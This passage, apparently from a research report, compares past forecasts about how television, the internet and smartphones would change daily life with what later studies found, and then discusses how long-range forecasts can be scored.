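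In Brazil, Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) studied birth rates as the Globo television network spread. Globo's evening soap operas drew very large audiences. Among their leading female characters under fifty, 72 percent had no children and 21 percent had only one, whereas Brazilian women in 1960 typically had about six. When the signal reached an area, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5 percent. This was similar to the effect of about a year and a half of extra schooling, and the fall was larger among poorer women. Parents in places with the signal were also more likely to name their babies after soap opera characters, which makes it more likely that the programmes themselves caused the fall in births.

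Raymond Williams's doubts in *Television* about calling a technology a cause apply to Brazil, where the cause was partly one network's decision about which stories to tell. Television with different stories might have left births unchanged, so a forecaster in 1937 would have had to predict the stories as well as the technology.

### X-rays from colour sets

In May 1967 General Electric announced that some of its large colour sets might be giving off too much X-radiation, and it began correcting roughly 90,000 of them. Colour sets ran at high voltages, and in the faulty ones a voltage-regulating tube sent out a narrow beam, mostly towards the floor. Federal officials then tested about 1,100 colour sets of various makes around Washington and found that some 6 percent gave off more than the recommended limit of 0.5 milliroentgens an hour, measured five centimetres from the surface. Nobody identified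 a viewer injured by the radiation.

President Johnson signed the Radiation Control for Health and Safety Act in October 1968, seventeen months after the announcement, and a binding limit for new sets followed in 1970. Officials could act quickly because an inspector's meter gives much the same reading in any living room, and the inspector doesn't need to know what the family would have done without a set. The manufacturer could also trace the fault to one part and replace it. Governments later treated concerns about mobile-phone radiation in much the same way. Television's effects on daily habits, such as a bedtime that moved by twenty minutes, couldn't be measured with a comparable instrument or fixed by replacing a part.

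### How the forecasts compare with the findings

| What researchers found | What forecasters had written | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| Less film-going and radio listening | The American Historical Association's pamphlet listed films; Siepmann expected radio to suffer most | Listed without a reliable size |
| Lower turnout in congressional elections | Arnheim expected citizens to feel closer to public affairs | Wrong direction |
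| Children's time with mass media roughly doubling | Sarnoff pictured a mostly mature audience | Wrong users |
| Fewer visits and club meetings | Arnheim's isolated viewer | Foreseen, then not watched |
| Later bedtimes | No television forecast, though the 1933 radio list mentions late hours | Never listed, as far as is known |
| Fewer births in Brazil | No forecast | Never listed, as far as is known |

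Bedtimes are the most doubtful entry. Many newspapers ran articles about television in the 1930s, and one may well have warned about tired children. Even if none did, anyone who had read Ogburn and Gilfillan's entry on late hours could have applied it to television. The entry on children is also a judgement call, because Sarnoff wrote about children, but as pupils watching lessons.

Arnheim made his prediction about isolation thirteen years before the freeze began. Between 1948 and 1952, researchers could have counted club members and evening visits in cities with and without a television station, then counted again when the remaining cities got stations. Half a century later, Gentzkow and Shapiro had to use votes and test scores because officials had collected those.

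## What did people expect of the internet, and what did it change?

Most forecasters of television described the technology well but were poor at predicting how people would spend their evenings with it. Some of the best early forecasters of the internet were wrong about the technology itself. In 1982, a group of Californian researchers based a forecast on a device that very few Americans ever bought, yet they anticipated several changes that the internet later brought.

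### Friends by interest, groceries by wire

In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor described what life would be like once distant computers could exchange messages. Both men at some point ran the Pentagon office that funded this work. At the time, the network they had in mind was a plan to link fourteen computers. They expected people to give up letters, telephone rarely and make few purely business trips. They also expected each person to have a program that would handle minor matters and have information about the person's friends and the people he or she looked up to.

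They also thought life online would be happier, because people would choose their closest contacts "more by commonality of interests and goals than by accidents of proximity". This forecast applies to both friendship and courtship, though most of their examples come from working life. They didn't estimate how many people would choose their friends this way, or consider what would happen to the neighbours and cousins people knew by accident.

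The forecast about business trips had a different problem. *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services* (Elton, 1991) described how planners of video conferencing counted existing trips and assumed that calls would replace some of them. Much of the value turned out to come from meetings that would otherwise have happened late, without a key person, or not at all. Gilfillan's subtraction gives a different answer in each case, and the number of existing trips doesn't show which case applies.

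Paul Baran, an engineer who had helped invent the way the internet moves data, was more specific about the home. In 1970, at the Institute for the Future, a forecasting group in California, he and a colleague asked a panel of experts about thirty possible home services. Roger W. Hough and Associates' *Pilot Study to Develop a Methodology to Forecast Canadian Demand* (1979) reprints the list, which includes banking, grocery orders, films from a video library, restaurant menus with reservations, paid work at home over a video link, and a "dedicated newspaper" arranged to suit each reader. *Forecasting the Internet*, the institute's tribute to Baran, makes a fair comparison between that newspaper and the news feeds of some forty years later.

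Unlike Ogburn and Gilfillan, Baran's panel estimated sizes for the items on its list, but only as markets. The panel expected the industry to get going around 1980 and reach $20 billion a year (Baran, 1975, *Broad-Band Interactive Communication Services to the Home*). A sales figure for films on demand doesn't show whether a family will watch more films or watch them in separate rooms. The date was also too early, and by 1975 Baran was writing another article to explain why nothing had happened yet. Hough and Associates partly blamed the method, since experts on a technology have no special skill at guessing what households will want from it.

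### The changes were right and the device was wrong

The Institute for the Future made another forecast in 1982, with $226,000 from the National Science Foundation. John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski and colleagues studied teletext, which sent pages of text one way to a television set, and videotex, which let the user reply. They expected effects as profound as those of the car and commercial television, according to a New York Times story reprinted by Poynter (2011). In excerpts published by the Pew Research Center, they imagined that by 1998 people who didn't have the service at home would probably have a neighbour who did.

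About a quarter of Americans were online in 1998, but they were using the internet. Videotex had failed long before. Viewtron, the best-known American service, signed up only 5,000 customers and lost $50 million before it closed in 1986. The researchers can be partly defended. Library Technology Guides noted at the time that they also used "videotex" as a general name for any system that brings electronic information to the home, which would include the internet.

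The forecasters predicted household life better than they predicted which device people would use. They expected programmers, analysts and other information workers to do much more of their work at home, outside office hours. Householders would get news bulletins limited to the topics they cared about, and information about their habits would flow back out of the home. People would find it easier to meet others who shared their interests, and "ties with traditional peer group members may break down".

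Other predictions failed. The researchers imagined voters deciding routine questions by electronic referendum, and perhaps hundreds of slates of candidates in place of two parties. Estonians have voted online since 2005, but in ordinary elections. A reader can switch to a personal news feed without anyone's permission, but routine referendums require a legislature to give up some of its power. That difference, which a forecaster could have noticed in 1982, probably explains much of why some predictions came true and others failed.

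Working from home took much longer to spread than the researchers expected. According to the Census Bureau, 5.7 percent of American workers mainly worked from home in 2019, and 17.9 percent did in 2021. The pandemic caused the jump, but far fewer people could have kept working from home without home internet connections.

The researchers knew they might be wrong and called for "continued monitoring" of the consequences (Education Week, 1982). They did not foresee how much people would want to talk to each other. Planners designed videotex to deliver information that companies had prepared, but Elton pointed out that communication among users turned out to be very important. The French Minitel was the only videotex system to attract a mass audience, and exchanging sexy messages was one of its attractions. The forecaster had made a similar mistake about what people would want in 1935, when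 expecting television to bring lectures into the home.

### Hopes and doubts in the early 1990s

Elon University and the Pew Internet project later collected predictions about the internet published between 1990 and 1995. According to Elon, most of the commentary held that the internet would widen people's social networks and increase civic involvement, though many writers worried about a loss of human contact. The writer Howard Rheingold, who was broadly hopeful about online communities, warned that every new communication technology brings people together in some ways and distances them in others.

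These were the opinions of people interested enough to publish, and "most" is the compilers' judgement. The database also contains few figures. Its entry for the technology writer Tom Forester, for example, gives the date, topic and publication of his statement, but no number of people and no year by which anyone could check it. Forester was describing the home as he saw it in the early 1990s, not making a prediction.

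Forester (1992), in *Megatrends or Megamistakes?*, argued that computers had changed society much less than nearly everyone had predicted. Fewer than 1 percent of American households used videotex, though an earlier forecast had predicted 5 percent by 1985. Home banking had flopped. Very few people telecommuted, and Forester, who had worked from home for seven years while bringing up a young family, blamed loneliness, family conflict and lack of space. Despite microwaves, video recorders, answering machines and portable phones, he wrote, "home life remains basically the same".

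His evidence is strong for the service that 5,000 people bought, which cannot have changed how a nation spent its evenings, but much weaker for the devices that did sell. He mentioned that people had bought 200 million video recorders worldwide, but gave no measurement of what families did before and after they got one. He also described executives who had become addicted to electronic mail and mobile phones, which suggests that some habits were already changing. He first gave this verdict in November 1991, a few months after the World Wide Web opened to the public.

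In the Netherlands, Bouwman and van der Duin's *Futures research, communication and the use of information and communication technology* (2007) revisited earlier research on the technology households would use in 2010. They thought futures researchers knew too little about how people communicate, and that communication scholars paid too little attention to the future. They proposed describing several social and political settings and asking what the same technology would do in each. Videotex shows why the setting matters. The French telephone company gave Minitel terminals away, while Britain's Prestel, which customers had to pay for, never attracted many users.

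In the foreword to *E-cultuur* (de Haan and Huysmans, 2002), the director of the Dutch government's social research institute wrote that cars, radio and television had changed Dutch culture profoundly, but almost never in the way people expected soon after each arrived. He thought it would take some decades to know what effects the internet had had.

### An hour online

In *Predicting the socio-technical future (and other myths)*, Anderson and Stoneman (2008) compare time-use diaries from four developed countries and find little change in the time that people aged 20 to 59 spent on paid work, social life, television and reading on weekdays. They conclude that computers, the internet and mobile phones had had little discernible effect on most of the behaviour that sociologists care about.

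The diaries run from the 1970s to about 2000, and only 14 percent of British adults went online in 1999, so they captured little internet use. A second result from the same chapter shows that internet use could have changed the averages only slightly. Anderson and Stoneman used a panel survey, which followed the same people before and after they got the internet. In the first year online, people who spent more time on the internet did not socialise measurably less, and web browsing mostly took time from television and from doing nothing. Over two years, each extra hour online was associated with about six minutes less socialising.

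Suppose that every British internet user in 1999 spent an hour a day online and lost six minutes of company as a result. The average across all adults would then have fallen by:

0.14 × 6 minutes = 0.84 minutes a day

That is about fifty seconds, too little for a national diary survey to distinguish from ordinary variation. By 2005, when 61 percent of adults went online, the same calculation gives nearly four minutes. Flat averages up to 2000 are therefore good evidence that the internet didn't rapidly transform how people spent their days, as some futurists had promised, but they can't rule out a small effect per user that added up as more people went online. The six-minute figure is also uncertain, since someone whose friends move away may go online more because they have nobody to visit.

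In 1995 Robert Kraut and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave Pittsburgh families a computer and an internet connection, in a project called HomeNet. Early on, Kraut told a local paper that the internet seemed to widen some people's interests and narrow others', and that nobody yet knew which effect would dominate. *Internet Paradox*, published in 1998, reported on 169 people from 73 households in their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more talked a little less with their families, saw their social circles shrink, and became slightly lonelier and more depressed.

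The changes were small, and the study had no comparison group of similar families without the internet. Many participants were teenagers, whose social circles often change anyway. When Kraut and colleagues returned to 208 of the participants for *Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002), most of the bad effects had disappeared. They also followed 406 people who had recently bought a computer or a television, and among them internet use generally went with more social contact and better well-being. Outgoing people gained most, while introverts who used the internet heavily tended to do worse.

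One likely reason for the reversal is that the internet had changed. In 1995 few relatives and friends were online, so a new user could mostly talk to strangers. A few years later, a user might spend the same hour messaging a sister. A network's effect on its users depends on who else uses it, so even careful measurements of the first users may be a poor guide to its effect on everyone.

Quirks of the telephone network have since allowed researchers to make better comparisons. In the 1990s the German telephone company laid fibre lines in parts of East Germany that later proved unsuitable for ordinary broadband, so many households there had to wait for it. In *Surfing Alone?* (2014), Stefan Bauernschuster, Oliver Falck and Ludger Woessmann found no sign that broadband reduced people's social ties, and children in homes with it took part in slightly more social activities. In Britain, connections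 slow down with distance from the local telephone exchange, and many exchange sites date from the 1930s. Andrea Geraci and colleagues (2022) used those distances and found that fast internet reduced civic and political engagement. Both results may be right, since the studies cover different countries, years and activities. Neither supports the hope that broadband would broadly revive civic life.

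Anderson and Stoneman report one encouraging result from the 2005 British election, where people with little interest in politics were more likely to vote if they used the internet heavily for political information. But they may have looked up that information because they had already decided to vote.

The four activities whose long-run trends they plotted did not include sleep. Francesco Billari, Osea Giuntella and Luca Stella (2018) used the layout of the German telephone network to estimate that people with broadband slept about 25 minutes less a night than similar people without it. That is about twice the difference Robinson found between television owners and non-owners. Phones and tablets connected to the same line may account for part of the lost sleep.

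### Couples who met online

*Disintermediating Your Friends* (2019), by Michael Rosenfeld, Reuben Thomas and Sonia Hausen, reports how a representative sample of Americans met their partners. Among heterosexual couples, the share who met online rose from about 2 percent of those who met in 1995 to about 39 percent of those who met in 2017. The share who met through friends fell from about a third to about 20 percent, and the shares who met through family, school, church and neighbours also declined.

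Most of these people would presumably have found a partner without the internet, so the effect on the number of couples may be small. The internet more clearly changed who meets whom and who introduces them. Earlier work by Rosenfeld and Thomas found that it mattered most to people with few potential partners nearby, such as gay men, lesbians and the middle-aged. Friends also lost some of their role as matchmakers. Licklider and Taylor had anticipated that relationships would depend less on accidents of proximity, but apparently nobody had foreseen the smaller role for friends.

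| What happened | What forecasters had written | Kind of miss |
|---|---|---|
| More work at home, mostly after 2020 | The 1982 researchers expected it by 1998 | Listed without a reliable size or date |
| News selected for each reader | Baran's panel; the 1982 researchers | Listed without a size |
| More couples meeting online | Licklider and Taylor, in general terms | Listed without a size |
| Friends introducing fewer couples | No forecast | Never listed, as far as is known |
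| Shorter sleep with broadband | No forecast | Never listed, as far as is known |
| Less civic engagement in Britain | Most commentators in the early 1990s expected more | Wrong direction, if the British result holds |

Electronic referenda fall outside the four kinds, because forecasters expected a change that didn't come. The weakening of old ties is harder to classify. The 1982 researchers foresaw it, and the HomeNet study began tracking it before most families were online. The National Science Foundation, which had funded the 1982 study, helped fund HomeNet. The findings changed within a few years, so a single round of interviews would have been misleading.

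### Could a diary have shown the change?

Anderson and Stoneman argue that their trends are flat because new technologies mostly change how people do things. People still spend about as long seeing friends, working and reading, but they arrange and carry out these activities differently. Anderson and Stoneman's best example is text messaging, which people came to use to keep in touch, organise protests, end relationships and look busy.

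Courtship is an example of a change that time-use data can miss. Suppose a couple who met through a friend has a two-hour dinner on a Friday in 1995, and a couple who met online does the same in 2017. A time-use diary would record both evenings as "restaurant, with partner, two hours". The average time per person would be the same even if every couple in the country met in a new way. Similarly, half an hour with a shared newspaper and half an hour with a personal news feed could both be recorded as thirty minutes of reading.

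Better time-use diaries capture some of these changes. If people record where they are, researchers can tell a day's work at the kitchen table from one at the office. If they also record who they are with, researchers can tell whether they spent an evening at home alone. British researchers added a column on the use of phones, tablets and computers to their national diary in 2014, too late for a comparison with the years before the internet. Even a very detailed diary covers only a day or two, so it can't show how a couple met in an earlier year.

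The diaries fit the argument but can't confirm it, because hours could look stable whether technology had changed how people do everything or had changed nothing. Telling the two apart takes separate evidence of how people do things, which Rosenfeld and colleagues supply for courtship. The evidence for conversation is much thinner, because few surveys in the 1980s asked people how they kept in touch with each of their friends.

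Anderson and Stoneman prefer to say that technology "mediates" daily life instead of having an "impact" on it. But by Gilfillan's definition, marrying someone you would otherwise never have met is a large effect. Rosenfeld could measure how common this had become because people remember how they met their partners, so a survey could ask about 1995 long afterwards. Few people could say as confidently what time they usually went to bed that year.

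## What did people expect of smartphones, and what did they change?

By April 2000 Britain had about 25 million mobile phones, nearly one for every two people. Few did much more than make calls and send texts. Anyone forecasting the smartphone could therefore see how people already used mobile calls and texts, but had to guess what the internet would add.

### Guesses from the age of the text message

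In *Perpetual Contact* (2002), James Katz and Mark Aakhus, communication researchers at Rutgers University, gathered early research on mobile phones, including studies of eight countries, from Finland to South Korea. David Phillips, in a review of the book, noted that across these studies people took personal calls in public places and received business calls in the bedroom. In their *Introduction*, Katz and Aakhus (2002) expected that phones would later arrange grocery deliveries and even "a blind date between two co-located individuals of matching interest profiles". Tinder, which matches people nearby, launched ten years later.

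The psychologist Kenneth Gergen's chapter in the same book, *Cell Phone Technology and the Challenge of Absent Presence*, is about people who are in the room while their attention is elsewhere. He thought books, radio, television and the internet had all encouraged this by bringing in distant voices that compete with family and neighbours. He expected the mobile phone of the time to do the reverse, because anyone who has the number can interrupt its owner at any hour, so people give it only to those they are close to. He gave the example of a man sitting behind him on a train from New York to Philadelphia, who rang "Maria" four times within the hour.

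But Gergen didn't expect this to last. He foresaw handsets with email, music and the web, and wrote that absent presence from outside the circle of intimates "will only be intensified". He made opposite forecasts for two versions of one device. A forecaster who considered only the 1999 handset would have expected the wrong effect. Someone who saw only the first headphone radios would likewise have misjudged what radio did for women at home. Gergen relied on anecdotes, admitted he came close to overstatement, and didn't estimate how much attention anyone would lose.

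Rheingold (2002), in *Smart Mobs*, was more interested in crowds. He had seen Tokyo teenagers use text messages to gather in public places, and Filipinos use them to organise the protests that brought down President Estrada. He predicted that large numbers of people would soon carry a connected device most of the time, follow animated maps on it, and warn friends about a restaurant's service while still there. The danger he stressed most was that telephone and media companies would take control of the network. According to a reader's blog notes, *smart mobs next social revolution* (2007), the book also lists threats to the quality of life, including the strain that constant convenience puts on people's sanity.

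### What the experts agreed about 2020

Between 2005 and 2011 the Pew Research Center and Elon University ran four surveys that asked technology experts and other keen internet users about life in 2020. Their forecasts about the phone itself were very accurate. In Pew Research Center's *Scenario 1* (2008), 77 percent of 578 experts mostly agreed that in 2020 "the mobile phone is the primary connection tool for most people in the world". Some dissenters thought wireless would always be too slow, and one thought a phone would have to project a 15-inch display. By 2023, 90 percent of American adults had a smartphone and about four in ten were online almost constantly, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' Use of Mobile Technology and Home Broadband* (2024).

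The questions about effects were harder to answer, and the answers are harder to score. Elon University's *2005-2011 Predictions for Digital Life 2020* (2020) reports that 56 percent of respondents to the 2007–08 survey agreed that "few lines divide professional time from personal time, and that's OK". Many office workers would agree that few lines remain but dispute that this is OK.

Two years later, in Pew Research Center's *Future of the Internet IV*, 76 percent of 895 respondents agreed that by 2020 internet use "has enhanced human intelligence". The statement included the claim that the writer Nicholas Carr, who had asked in a magazine essay whether Google was making people stupid, was wrong. eWeek reported that 81 percent of the 371 experts who regularly took part agreed. Considering their friendships and marriages, 85 percent of the same respondents agreed that the internet "has mostly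 been a positive force on my social world" (Pew Research Center's *Overview of responses* gives 14 percent for the opposite view).

The 2011 question about attention offered two statements, both of which began by saying that the brains of multitasking teenagers and young adults would be "wired" differently from those of people over 35. In the first, "overall it yields helpful results", because the young would learn more and get better at finding answers. In the second, the results were "baleful", and the young would not retain information, would lack face-to-face social skills, and would depend on their devices in unhealthy ways. Pew Research Center's *Millennials will benefit and suffer due to their hyperconnected lives* (2012) reports that 55 percent of 1,021 respondents chose the helpful version and 42 percent the baleful one. Many of the 55 percent said they were expressing a hope, so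 Pew thought the true split was nearer even.

Pew offered no statement for anyone who expected young people to search better and concentrate worse, or who expected young people's brains to be wired like everyone else's. None of the statements specified how large a change would be. Pew designed them to provoke written comments and warned that they weren't formal forecasts.

The comments were in some ways better forecasts than the votes. Respondents in 2010 wrote that time online takes away from time face to face, and some expected new syndromes, "variations of depression caused by the lack of meaningful quality relationships". Ten years later the futurist Jamais Cascio, who had argued against Carr, told Elon University that he had "entirely missed" the internet's effect on emotion and that most other forecasters had too. He was probably right about most of them, but a few respondents in the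 same series of surveys had predicted it, though they didn't indicate how many teenagers it might affect.

### The inquiry into radiation

Meanwhile the British government had asked the Independent Expert Group on Mobile Phones, scientists working under Sir William Stewart, whether mobile phones harmed people's health. *Mobile Phones and Health* (2000), usually called the Stewart Report, concluded that radiation below the existing guidelines did not seem to harm the general population. Because some evidence pointed to subtle biological effects, the group recommended that Britain take a precautionary approach and adopt international limits, which were about five times stricter for the public than for workers.

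Stewart's group did consider some harms unrelated to radiation. It found that phone calls while driving substantially raised the risk of an accident, and that hands-free phones were about as bad as hand-held ones. It also heard from people distressed by masts near their homes. But its report discussed attention mainly in terms of drivers' reactions or the possible effects of radio waves on the brain, neither of which covers a person looking at a phone during dinner.

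In November 2000 the health minister Yvette Cooper told Parliament that the government would fund independent research with "a budget of several million pounds" (Hansard (2000)). Government and industry shared the cost of the resulting Mobile Telecommunications and Health Research Programme, which ran until 2012 and concentrated on cancer, brain function and exposure near masts. Stewart remained worried about children. In a 2005 interview reported in The Independent's *Don't give a mobile to your child, warns expert*, he said that no child of eight or under should have a mobile, because of possible tumours. His follow-up report that year still found no hard evidence of harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *Children face mobile phone risks says study*. The programme's final report in 2014 found none either.

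It isn't fair to blame Stewart's group for ignoring social media in 2000, when the public was asking about radiation. A meter can measure radiation, as it could the X-rays from colour televisions in 1967. The research programme is easier to fault, because it was still running five years after the first iPhone. By then its researchers could have asked the same families every year about bedtimes and who they spent time with, as well as exposure. Researchers on the government's next large project, the Study of Cognition, Adolescents and Mobile Phones, did ask such questions. They recruited about 6,600 London pupils from 2014, partly to look for effects of radio waves, and reported in 2019 that pupils who used phones at night slept worse, particularly if they used them in a dark room. But the study began too late to record how such pupils slept before they had smartphones.

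### Paying people to log off

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri and colleagues recruited 2,743 American Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. About 61 percent named less than $102. The researchers randomly chose some of this group, paid them $102 to deactivate, and let the rest keep using Facebook.

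Logging off Facebook freed about an hour a day, which people spent partly with friends and family and partly watching television alone. Afterwards they knew less about the news, by about 0.19 standard deviations, and held less polarised political views. Their well-being improved by 0.09 standard deviations. After the trial they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, which suggests that some of their earlier use was habit.

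In 2025 Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues published a much larger trial, with about 35,000 users, run in the weeks before the 2020 election. People who left Facebook for six weeks reported a better emotional state than people who left for one week, by 0.06 standard deviations. The difference for Instagram was 0.04. These results suggest that the effect on adults is small but not zero.

In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention, mental health, and subjective well-being*, Noah Castelo, Kostadin Kushlev and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adults to install an app that blocked all internet access on their phones for two weeks. Participants could still call, text and use computers. Half started at once and half two weeks later, so the second group served as a comparison. Daily phone screen time roughly halved from more than five hours. People spent more time exercising,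 being outdoors and seeing others in person. Their scores on a test of sustained attention improved by about as much as they would normally decline over ten years of ageing, and their symptoms of depression fell by more than antidepressants typically reduce them in trials.

These gains are far larger than Allcott's, but there are reasons to discount them. The volunteers knew what the researchers were testing and could tell that their phone's internet was blocked. Only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. However, Castelo's team removed the web, video, games and every social network at once, so a larger effect than from removing Facebook alone would not be surprising.

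The evidence that a phone distracts people just by being nearby is weaker. In Elon University's 2020 interviews, Carr cited experiments by Adrian Ward in which people did worse on mental tests with their own phone on the desk, even when it was silenced. Ana Ruiz Pardo and John Paul Minda repeated the work in 2022 and found no such effect.

### Alone, and alone together

Unlike the trials, time-use diaries cover the years before smartphones. Viji Diane Kannan and Peter Veazie (2023) used the American national diary, which began in 2003. Time spent alone rose from 285 minutes a day that year to 309 in 2019. Time with friends in person fell from 60 minutes a day to 34, or by about a minute and a half a day each year. The pandemic then pushed both figures much further.

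The diary can't show how much of this is due to phones, because Americans were also marrying later and streaming more television over those years. It also counts someone who spends an evening on the sofa messaging four friends as alone, which doesn't establish that this person is lonelier than someone who sat through a dull party in 2003.

British diaries come closer to what Gergen described. Killian Mullan and Stella Chatzitheochari (2019) compared children aged 8 to 16 in 2000 and 2015. Children were at home at the same time as a parent for 379 minutes a day in 2015, up from 347 in 2000. The part of that time when they didn't describe themselves as being *with* the parent rose from 95 minutes to 136, which more than accounts for the increase. Time in shared activities, such as meals and television, changed little overall. By this measure, families had kept their time together and added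 time apart in the same house, some of which may have replaced time the children would once have spent outside.

### Phone-free schools and an age limit

Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) studied 91 English schools that banned phones at different times. Exam results rose by about 0.06 standard deviations after a ban, and by 0.14 among the weakest pupils, while the strongest gained nothing. Researchers who repeated the study in Sweden found no gain.

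Bans seem to do less for mental health. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools with strict or permissive phone rules. Pupils at strict schools used their phones about 40 minutes less during the school day but about the same amount as other pupils over the whole week, and their mental well-being was no better. Strict schools may have adopted their rules because they already had more trouble, which would hide a benefit. But the rules may also have little benefit if pupils make up the time in the evening.

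Australia went further and, since 10 December 2025, has required large social networks to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. In January 2026 the government announced that companies had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Many children had several accounts, so the total exceeds the number of Australian children aged 8 to 15. The figure doesn't show how those children spent their evenings afterwards, because a child can open a new account with a false age or watch videos without logging in.

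The national regulator commissioned researchers to follow more than 4,000 young people and their families for at least two years, so one year of the law can't settle much about its effect on depression. The law also took effect across the whole country on the same day, so no Australian town can serve as a comparison. Researchers can compare teenagers just under 16 with those just over it, but they are often friends, and when a fifteen-year-old loses her account, it affects the sixteen-year-old who used to message her. Comparing Australia with New Zealand avoids that problem but introduces every other difference between the two countries.

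### Are phones making teenagers ill?

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks the evidence is already strong enough to act on. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), he argues that smartphones and social media replaced a childhood of play and meeting friends between about 2010 and 2015. He says children then slept less, spent less time with friends, had trouble concentrating and became addicted, and that this increased anxiety and depression, especially among girls. In a yearly US government survey, the share of 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 8 percent in 2010 to about 16 percent in 2019.

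The psychologist Candice Odgers disagreed in her review of the book for *Nature*. She accepts that many young people are in distress and that the platforms need reform. But she wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for effects as large as Haidt suggests and had found none, or small and mixed ones. She thinks studies that follow teenagers over time mostly show that those who are already unhappy use social media more, or differently.

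Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski made the best-known estimate of the link between digital technology use and teenagers' well-being in 2019. Using surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers, they found that technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt, Jean Twenge and others replied that this average mixes television with Instagram and boys with girls. They accept that the correlation is tiny for all screens together, but put it at around 0.15 to 0.2 for girls and social media. Orben has also found differences by age and sex. In British data, she and her colleagues (2022) found that heavier social media use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later for girls of about 11 to 13 and boys of about 14 to 15.

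The two sides are closer on the small numbers than their public argument suggests, and a rough calculation shows what still divides them. Suppose that depression scores follow a bell curve and that social media worsens every teenager's score by 0.09 standard deviations, the size of Allcott's effect on adults' well-being. The share above the cut-off for depression would then go from

8 percent → about 9.4 percent

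That is about 350,000 more depressed teenagers among some 25 million Americans aged 12 to 17. The effect is serious and diffuse, but it is less than a fifth of the actual rise. The average score would have had to worsen by about 0.4 standard deviations to produce the whole rise.

Haidt answers that trials of individuals miss most of the effect. A girl who leaves Instagram by herself may lose touch with her friends, but if her whole class left, they might start meeting again. The argument is reasonable, as it was for television, where one family giving up its set would not bring the neighbors back to their porches. The one good test so far comes from Facebook, which opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) compared campuses that had it with campuses still waiting, as economists had done with television stations, and found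 that it worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations. This supports Haidt on the direction of the effect but gives little support for a much larger group effect. However, Facebook in 2005 was a website used on a computer, and the students were several years older than the girls he worries about most.

Critics also doubt that all of the recorded rise in teenage depression and self-harm is real, because American doctors began screening teenagers for depression more often during the 2010s and hospitals changed how they recorded self-harm. Haidt replies that self-harm rose in other English-speaking countries too. Odgers and others point to countries where teenagers got smartphones just as early and suicides didn't rise.

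A trial that took whole friendship groups of 12- to 15-year-olds off social media for months would give direct evidence on the disagreement. Orben and the epidemiologist Dan Lewer designed one for about 4,000 pupils in Bradford, in northern England, using an app that limits social media for entire year groups. If year groups improve by 0.05 to 0.1 standard deviations, Haidt's network argument will look weak. An improvement of 0.3 or more would mean that the trials on individuals had been badly misleading.

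### What forecasters can be said to have missed

| What happened | What forecasters had written | Kind of miss | How firm is the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couples meeting through phones | Katz and Aakhus | Listed without a size | Firm |
| More time at home but apart | Gergen | Foreseen, then barely watched | Fairly firm; the phone's share is unknown |
| Worse sleep among night-time users | Apparently nobody in these books and surveys | Never listed | Firm as a link, weaker as a cause |
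| Less time with friends | 85 percent expected the internet to help their relationships | Wrong direction, if phones are responsible | Decline firm, cause disputed |
| Lower mood | A few comments in 2010; Cascio "entirely missed" it | Listed without a size | Small for adults, disputed for teenagers |

The last column matters most for mood. If Haidt is right, the experts of 2010 overlooked one of the largest changes in young people's health in decades, and their 85 percent looks complacent. If Odgers is right, the effect on the average teenager is so small that forecasters who left it out made no serious error, and the respondents who warned of new forms of depression exaggerated. Until researchers settle the size of the effect, nobody can say which group of forecasters did worse.

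## How accurate are forecasts of social effects when they are scored?

Four well-documented technologies can't show how often forecasters are right in general. That takes a retrospective assessment, a study that scores many old forecasts against what happened. Only a few people have done one, and most of them scored forecasts of machines, populations and oil prices. There is little evidence on social effects, and it mostly suggests that forecasters predicted them poorly.

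### Marking an old forecast

Many discussions of forecasting start from famous blunders. American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) retells one of the best known, in which William Orton, the president of Western Union, declined to buy Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patents for $100,000 in 1876. Some versions add an internal report that called Bell's plan "idiotic", but Elon University, which reprints the report, warns that it may be apocryphal. People repeat such stories because they are funny, while hardly anyone collects the ordinary forecasts from 1876 that came true.

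Even a genuine quotation can make a forecast look worse than it was. In 1878 Sir William Preece, the chief engineer of the British Post Office, said that Americans needed telephones more than the British did, because Britain had "a superabundance of messengers, errand boys and things of that kind". Collectors of bad predictions count this as a blunder, but Preece was comparing the telephone with its substitutes, as Gilfillan later recommended, and British households did adopt the telephone far more slowly than American ones.

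Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for better evidence than anecdotes. His *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) reports that most writers who think long-range forecasting works list a few successful forecasts, while most skeptics list a few failed ones. Scoring every forecast in a document avoids this selective choice of examples.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), written for Open Philanthropy, scored forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The team extracted 769 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and discarded eight, mostly for vague wording. They then searched for evidence of whether and when each event had happened, using at least two sources where possible, and a senior analyst checked the verdicts. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's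 span on either side of the predicted date, so a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 passed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

A rule like this can greatly change a forecast's score. In 1912 Gilfillan promised readers "the home theatre of 1930", with talking pictures or "electric vision" cheap enough for every home. For a forecast 18 years ahead, Mullins's rule would allow a window from about 1925 to 1935. Most American homes had no television until the mid-1950s, so the forecast fails under that rule, but it would score very well with a judge who asked only whether it eventually came true.

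Many forecasts are too vague for either judge to score. Muehlhauser's examples include a 1964 forecast of a central data store with "wide access" by some date between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Forecasters also rarely state how sure they are, and being right half the time is a good result for forecasts made at even odds but a poor one for forecasts made with 90 percent confidence. A forecaster can also raise their score by predicting things that nobody doubts.

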